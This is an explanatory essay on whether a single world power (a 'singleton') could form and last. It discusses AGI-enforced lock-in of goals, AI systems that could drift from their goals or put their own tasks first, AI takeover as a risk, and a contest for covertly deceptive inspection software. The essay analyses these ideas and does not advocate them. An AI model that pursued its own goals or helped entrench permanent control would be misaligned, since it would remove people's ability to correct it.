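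| Cause of collapse | How AI might remove it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | A ruler might live indefinitely or leave power to an AI with the same goals | An undying ruler could still change their mind |
| Revolt | Machines could detect and suppress it early | Rebels could hack or deceive the machines |
| Defection of elites | AI systems could do the work of officers and officials | The few people left at the top could quarrel |
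| Economic failure | AI could keep production going without willing workers | A bad plan would affect the whole world, with no other economy to learn from |
| Foreign rivals | AI might help the singleton disarm them and keep others from forming | A region could break away, or outsiders could arrive from space |
| Changing beliefs | Rulers could control information or design citizens who approve of them | The rulers or their AI systems could come to understand their own principles differently |

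AI seems most likely to remove the first three causes, if it does what the rulers intend. It would help less against mistakes. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI adviser needn't be afraid, but a ruler who punished unwelcome advice could also train an AI to stop giving it.

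### AGI and Lock-in

Before 2022, the idea that AI could make a society stable for an extremely long time had little detailed support. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called it one of the weakest points in his own case for the importance of this century and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, supplied a fuller argument. They concluded that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how a dominant power could use this method to preserve a constitution:

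1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country, or every police and military robot might obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. As newer AI systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

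MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Human institutions have to rely on later judges, who may disagree with the founders or misunderstand them.

Keeping the AI's files intact is probably the easiest part of preserving a singleton. Suppose the weights take up 10 trillion bits, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. Once a year, a program compares the copies and corrects each bit by majority vote. With five copies, the vote produces a wrong bit about once every 10,000 years. With nine copies, this happens about once every 800 trillion years. These figures assume that errors in different copies are independent. Majority voting would not protect against a saboteur who can alter most of the copies at once.

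The argument depends on two large assumptions: that alignment succeeds, and that no outsider is strong enough to interfere. If alignment fails, error correction will preserve the wrong goals just as well. The estimate of millions of years applies to an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create and have equipped to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it.

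### Lasting control without a dictator

MacAskill uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have turned out differently, last for a large part of civilisation's future, and predictably make that future better or worse. He thinks several developments could have such effects even if nobody ruled the world.

Two countries could sign a treaty and have AGI enforce it forever, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it. People who stopped ageing could keep their wealth and political influence indefinitely. Parents, companies and governments could design children or AI systems to share their beliefs, which would remove the disagreement between generations that has often driven moral change. Adults might also edit their own minds; a religious zealot, for example, could choose to become so certain that no later evidence would change their beliefs.

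Military technology could also preserve a division of power. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, whoever held a region could keep it. MacAskill thinks this might be true of star systems, in which case how they were shared out would matter enormously. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest.

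A government could stay in power indefinitely without having a perfect method of control at the start. MacAskill describes rulers who can secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of collapse declines. Suppose the first period lasts ten years and carries a 10% risk of collapse, and each later period is twice as long as the last. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and will almost certainly collapse eventually. If the risk halves each period, it has about an 81% chance of never collapsing.

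Past rulers have got better at staying in power, but their risk of losing it has never shrunk this reliably. MacAskill expects the future to be different because AI could improve planning, and because technology will stop producing surprises once people have discovered nearly everything they can. That seems plausible in the distant future, but a singleton would probably form during an intelligence explosion, when surprises would be most frequent.

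### Stable government and fixed values

Jess Riedel, one of the three who wrote *AGI and lock-in*, had earlier treated lock-in as a combination of two things: a singleton run by AGI, and values that don't change. *What is lock-in?* quotes this definition from 2021. Either can exist without the other:

| | Values can change | Values are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **A singleton stays in power** | A world republic that forbids secession but lets voters change most laws | A world government whose AI enforces a constitution that nobody can amend |
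| **No lasting singleton** | Today's world of competing states | Independent star systems whose founders designed all later inhabitants to share their beliefs |

The republic could correct a terrible policy, but the government with the unchangeable constitution could not, even if every citizen wanted it to. MacAskill argues that whether values persist matters more than whether a particular regime survives. A dictator could stay in power for a million years and still become kinder, or reflect at length and then give up power. MacAskill doubts this is likely, because dictators don't have to justify themselves to anyone or listen to opposing arguments. He also expects the people who win such power to be unusually cruel or narcissistic.

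A singleton could also preserve some of the variety found among separate states. Today, people can leave a badly governed country, and its neighbours may overtake it or inspire reform. FEE, an American free-market foundation, says the West's example played an important role in the fall of Communism in Eastern Europe. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain different societies in different regions so that people could still compare them.

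If voters can change every rule of a singleton's government, they can vote to let regions leave or to abolish the government. To guarantee its own survival, a singleton would need at least one rule that voters cannot change.

### What could still end a singleton

The founders of a singleton might give it the wrong goals. For example, if it were committed to equal votes for all citizens, whoever mass-produced digital citizens could win every election. Some mistakes would weaken the singleton until it collapsed, while others would leave it in full control of a world its founders never wanted.

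A singleton's AI systems could also change how they interpret the goals. Reloading the original AGI helps with this, but an AGI from 2040 would know nothing about the disputes of 3040. Someone would have to brief it, and a dishonest briefing could produce almost any ruling. If the AGI instead kept learning about the world, its goals might shift. The founders could load a fresh copy for each case and have several rival parties brief it, which would make deception harder but would also bring competing factions back into the government.

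Factions could still form within a singleton. Regional governments might want more resources, and AI systems with different tasks might each put their own task first. A group that grew faster than the rest could eventually challenge the centre, as 51 people outgrow the other 49 in Davidson's example. To prevent this, the singleton would have to control growth as well as weapons.

A singleton could also end by choice. Czechoslovakia's politicians peacefully divided their country at the end of 1992 without a foreign power forcing them to. A singleton's rulers might decide that the emergency that created it had passed, or its constitution might contain an expiry date. The expiry date would be most credible if the AI systems that enforced the constitution also enforced that date.

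New technology might help rebels more than rulers. Bostrom notes that wider use of cryptography could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control, and the same secrecy could help opponents organise against an existing one. A cheap weapon that a few people could build in secret would be a greater threat, because the singleton would have to stop every attempt. It could ban research to prevent such discoveries, but it would also miss inventions that might protect it.

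Distance would become a serious problem for a singleton if people or AI systems settled other stars. News of a rebellion at the nearest star system would take more than four years to reach Earth, and a response would take at least as long again. Rebels 50,000 light years away would have 100,000 years to prepare. The centre could send a copy of its AGI with every group of settlers, but it couldn't quickly correct a copy that went wrong. If a star system's defences were strong enough to keep out any outsider, the centre couldn't retake it either. The settlements might stop obeying a single government but keep the same values for ever. Under Bostrom's broad definition, they could still count as one singleton if those values kept them acting together.

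Another civilisation within reach would also end the singleton by definition, even if that civilisation never attacked. MacAskill thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if life on Earth died out. A singleton that had given up invention for the sake of stability would be badly prepared to meet them, like Caplan's hermit kingdom, which stagnated while its neighbours kept learning.

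## Whether the long run leads to a singleton, and whether it should

The *singleton hypothesis* is the claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005, Bostrom called it an open question but thought it more likely true than not, though he gave no date or calculation.

A world republic or a universal moral code would satisfy the hypothesis, as would conquest by a superpower or an AI company. According to the EA Forum wiki entry created by Pablo, humanity would only have to behave roughly like a coherent agent. The hypothesis also requires only that a singleton form "eventually". If the chance of this happening stayed at 1% per century, the cumulative chance over 10,000 years would be about 63%.

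Even if a singleton forms, it may not last. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government could last a million years and still rule for only a tiny fraction of the Earth's remaining habitable time.

### Bostrom's reasons

Bostrom offers four grounds for his view:

- People have organised themselves in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies. If this trend continues, it ends in a singleton.
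- New technology could make central control easier. His examples include surveillance, reliable lie detectors, mind control and AI.
- A breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could give one agency a decisive lead.
- People may come to want a singleton if global problems get worse and nothing else solves them. A disaster could speed this up, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

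He also thought that cryptography could work against a singleton by hampering central control, and that people might resist one if they believed creating it was too costly or dangerous.

A decisive lead may never appear. The historical trend would matter even then, so it needs its own test.

### Does history point towards one government?

The journalist Robert Wright argues for the trend in his book *Nonzero* (1999), which Bostrom cites. The title refers to non-zero-sum games, the game theory term for games that both players can win, as both sides can gain from trade. Wright argues that people keep finding new ways to gain from cooperation, which makes societies larger and more complex. Agriculture and cities, for example, arose independently in several parts of the world. He expects problems such as disease and terrorism to extend cooperation to the whole planet, though perhaps through bodies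 like the World Trade Organization rather than a world government.

Andrew Berry, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, suggests a more mundane explanation. The first societies were about as simple as a society can be, so any change had to make them more complex. Nobody can rerun history, also, to see how often it turns out the same way. The repeated appearance of cities suggests a common cause, but doesn't show that the cause was a drive to cooperate. Berry sees no reason for the trend to reach a final point either.

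The last step, to a world government, also differs from the earlier ones. Fukuyama notes in *Evolution's Hidden Purpose* that in Wright's own account, people cooperate partly to compete with other groups or fight them. A world government would have no outsiders to fight, so it would lack one of the main forces that built nations. Assadi also objects that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

The number of states has grown since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193. Some of the later members were already independent in 1945, but most of the increase came from the break-up of empires. International bodies have a mixed record over the same period. Wright cited the WTO and the European Union as hopeful signs in a talk reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2001). The EU has since grown from 15 members to 27, but Britain left in 2020. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing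 cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

### Wendt's inevitable world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt makes a stronger claim than Wright. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that a single body will eventually hold a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

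Two forces drive the process. People and groups want others to recognise them as equals with rights, and they will often risk their lives for it. Meanwhile, states with no authority above them keep developing better weapons, which makes war more destructive. Wendt thinks these forces make every arrangement unstable except the last:

| Stage | What states accept | Why it doesn't last |
|---|---|---|
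| System of states | Nothing; they treat one another as enemies | War becomes too costly, and conquered peoples revolt |
| Society of states | One another's sovereignty, though limited wars remain legitimate | Citizens keep dying in ever more destructive wars |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of all disputes | If one state turns aggressive, nobody has to help its victims |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can leave and rearm |
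| World state | A common authority that enforces everyone's rights | Wendt expects it to be stable |

In Wendt's account, the world could skip stages or slip back for a time. If the Axis powers had conquered the world in the 1940s, he argues, either the conquered peoples would eventually have broken away, or their rulers would have had to recognise them as equals, which would have produced a stable world state by another path. He sees the great powers as the biggest obstacle to a world state, because they are strong enough to refuse it. He expects them to give in as small states and terrorist groups acquire more destructive weapons.

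Wendt also says that a world state, with no outsiders to define itself against, could define itself against its own past, much as memories of two world wars helped to unite Europe. That might work for the first few generations, but less well as memories of war fade.

Wendt's explanation for the growth in the number of states is less convincing. He sees the end of the colonial empires as progress towards a world state, because peoples must gain recognition as equals before they can unite freely. This is a reasonable account of decolonisation. But if mergers and break-ups both support the theory, it's hard to say what could count against it within a human lifetime.

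Shannon (2005) objects in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that Wendt's theory neglects human choice and also relies on it. Leaders have to decide to give up the right to make war, and they might decide not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls Wendt somewhat of an outlier and reports that practically nobody in these debates wants a centralised world government with the powers of a state.

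AI could also undermine Wendt's mechanism. He expects unequal empires to fall because people resist them, but a ruler with loyal machines might suppress resistance indefinitely. A great power with much better AI might also protect itself from small states' weapons, and would then have no need to share power with them. The trend gives some reason to expect larger alliances and more international rules, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the world will ever have a single government, or whether such a government would treat people as equals.

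### Four ways a singleton could form

A singleton could form through force, economic growth, consent or a gradual convergence of views. A lead in AI affects these routes very differently.

| Route | What a lead in AI contributes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Better weapons, defences and intelligence | Nuclear retaliation and sabotage |
| Economic dominance | Faster growth than everyone else | Technology spreads, and rich countries can still refuse demands |
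| Agreement | Little, and it may make the leader less willing to share power | States don't trust one another to keep their word |
| Convergence of values | Little, unless the leader's AI shapes what everyone believes | People may go on disagreeing |

Agreement would require governments to hand power over themselves to a common body. Today's international bodies mostly can't compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seeks nuclear weapons, but it can't force that country to stop. Assadi would count such organisations as a world government once they could enforce their own decisions. He adds that the push for a world government might come from somewhere unexpected. In the year 600, someone asked which state might come to control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought of the Persian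 and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

Technology could make promises between states easier to trust. Countries might deposit money that they would lose by breaking a treaty, or rivals might jointly build robots to enforce one. But joint projects give each side a chance to cheat. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote inspection software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The software had to appear to work correctly while secretly helping one side. The winning program would have accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have dismantled fakes and kept its weapons.

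Values might converge for several reasons. Some political disputes are really about which policies work, and better evidence could settle them. If there are discoverable moral facts, people might come to agree on them as they do on physics. Even if there aren't, careful reflection might lead most people to similar conclusions. None of this is certain, and people with the same values can still come into conflict, as when two rulers each want to dominate the world.

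The singleton hypothesis could therefore be true even if AI never gives anyone a decisive advantage. A singleton could still form through agreement or convergence, though that would probably take much longer.

### What a singleton could prevent

Bostrom's main argument for a good singleton is that it could solve global coordination problems. For example, it could end arms races, which are expensive even when they never lead to war.

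His argument about space relies on a model by Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony uses local resources to build ships, which travel on to found new colonies. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system, so the first to arrive gets it. The model then works as follows:

1. Some colonists stay to build lasting societies, while others put everything they have into sending ships onward.
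2. The second group reaches new systems first. After enough generations its descendants make up the whole frontier, whatever the original settlers wanted.
3. Competition uses up any surplus. If more than one ship from each colony typically survived to found another, colonists could leave earlier with fewer ships and pull ahead. At the fastest possible frontier, only one ship per colony survives on average. If a colony launches a million ships, 999,999 of them fail.

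In Hanson's account, the colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth, and those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building stable civilisations. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks.

The conclusion depends on colonists going through many generations. If one type leaves 1% more descendants per generation than another, its numbers relative to the other type grow by only about 10% over ten generations, but by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 generations. *Space races* argues that colonists who travelled very long distances at each step would go through few generations and use limited resources, so competition might affect them differently. Assadi mentions that settlers with gentler aims might also compete hard at first and pursue those aims once their territory is safe.

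Hanson wrote in 2008 that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton could provide that coordination, but it would probably have to set the rules before ships left at a large fraction of the speed of light, because it couldn't easily catch them afterward.

Bostrom also hopes that a singleton could prevent extreme inequality. If one state or person gained superintelligence first, they might take most of the world's resources. A singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. However, that state or person might well form a singleton too, so this argument favors one kind of singleton over another.

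His last concern is harmful evolution. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers digital minds that can copy themselves and compete for work. If one type spent a fifth of its time on music and friendship while another worked constantly, the second would earn more, afford more copies, and eventually replace the first. Consciousness could also disappear if it didn't help minds do their jobs. A country that restricted such competition might lose to countries that didn't, but a singleton could restrict it everywhere.

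Something similar may have happened when farming spread. Assadi notes that early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. But farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers gradually displaced their neighbours, though probably few people would have chosen this outcome.

### When nobody outside can help

A singleton could also be terrible, and then the whole of civilisation would suffer. States can go badly wrong too, but other states limit the damage. Under a world government, dissidents could not flee abroad as the philosopher John Locke did in 1683, when he left England for the Netherlands. He came home after the revolution of 1688.

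A government that can solve global problems isn't necessarily a good one. Fukuyama points out that a dictatorship and a democracy can both provide public goods, but life under them is very different. He thinks planetary government might arrive only after nuclear war, environmental collapse and epidemics, and might then be a giant police state. Trying to create a singleton by force could also start the kind of war the singleton was supposed to prevent.

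Bostrom replies that a good singleton could preserve differences between its regions, or limit itself to a few tasks such as preventing war. Both ideas help, but they leave the centre in charge. Regional differences would last only as long as the centre allowed them, unless local governments had some power to resist it. Even a short list of rules could require intrusive supervision. Enforcing a ban on large missiles takes little more than satellites and inspections of known sites, but for a ban on engineered viruses, inspectors might need to enter any laboratory or home. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacks Wright in its review of *Nonzero* for welcoming a supranational agency with intrusive search powers, and warns of "global tyranny".

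### The case for many powers

Supporters of a multipolar world can still want to change the present one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most liberal theorists think a world government is largely unnecessary for preventing war, poverty or environmental disaster, but still want stronger international institutions.

Independent groups can sometimes manage a shared problem without a ruler. Assadi gives the example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who divided their waters into numbered spots in the 1970s. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the system themselves. Countries have also cooperated to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These cases are encouraging, but agreements about powerful AI would have to survive a much greater temptation to cheat, because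 cheating could let one group conquer the others, which breaking a fishing rota could not.

Strong defences could help where agreements fail. If each society could protect itself with few resources, it could keep customs that made it less competitive, as some hunter-gatherers did on islands that farmers couldn't reach. Assadi doubts that anyone knows whether future technology will favour defence. He argues that people will probably need some combination of world government, strong cooperation and strong defence to choose their future instead of leaving it to competition. If each of the three has a 50% chance of being absent, given that the previous ones are absent, there is at least a 12.5% chance that competition will determine the future, assuming that neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first.

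The choice between one power and many depends largely on which disasters would spread. Having many governments is safer when a disaster stays local. Suppose that any government has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. With one world government, there is a 10% chance that everyone lives under tyranny. With ten independent governments, the chance that all ten become tyrannies is one in 10 billion, and any that stay free can take in refugees. A single government is safer when a disaster would spread, provided that it is no more reckless than the governments it replaces. If any government has a 1% chance of releasing something that kills everyone, ten governments carry a total risk of about 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single government.

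People also disagree about what a good future would look like, and they may all be partly wrong. Independent societies can try different answers, but the founders of a singleton might impose a mistake on everyone. A stable singleton might also never allow its members to separate, whereas a multipolar world can unite later. These seem good reasons not to create a singleton until people understand much better what they want from it. Some decisions can't wait that long. For example, states would have to settle the rules for claiming other star systems before the first ships left.
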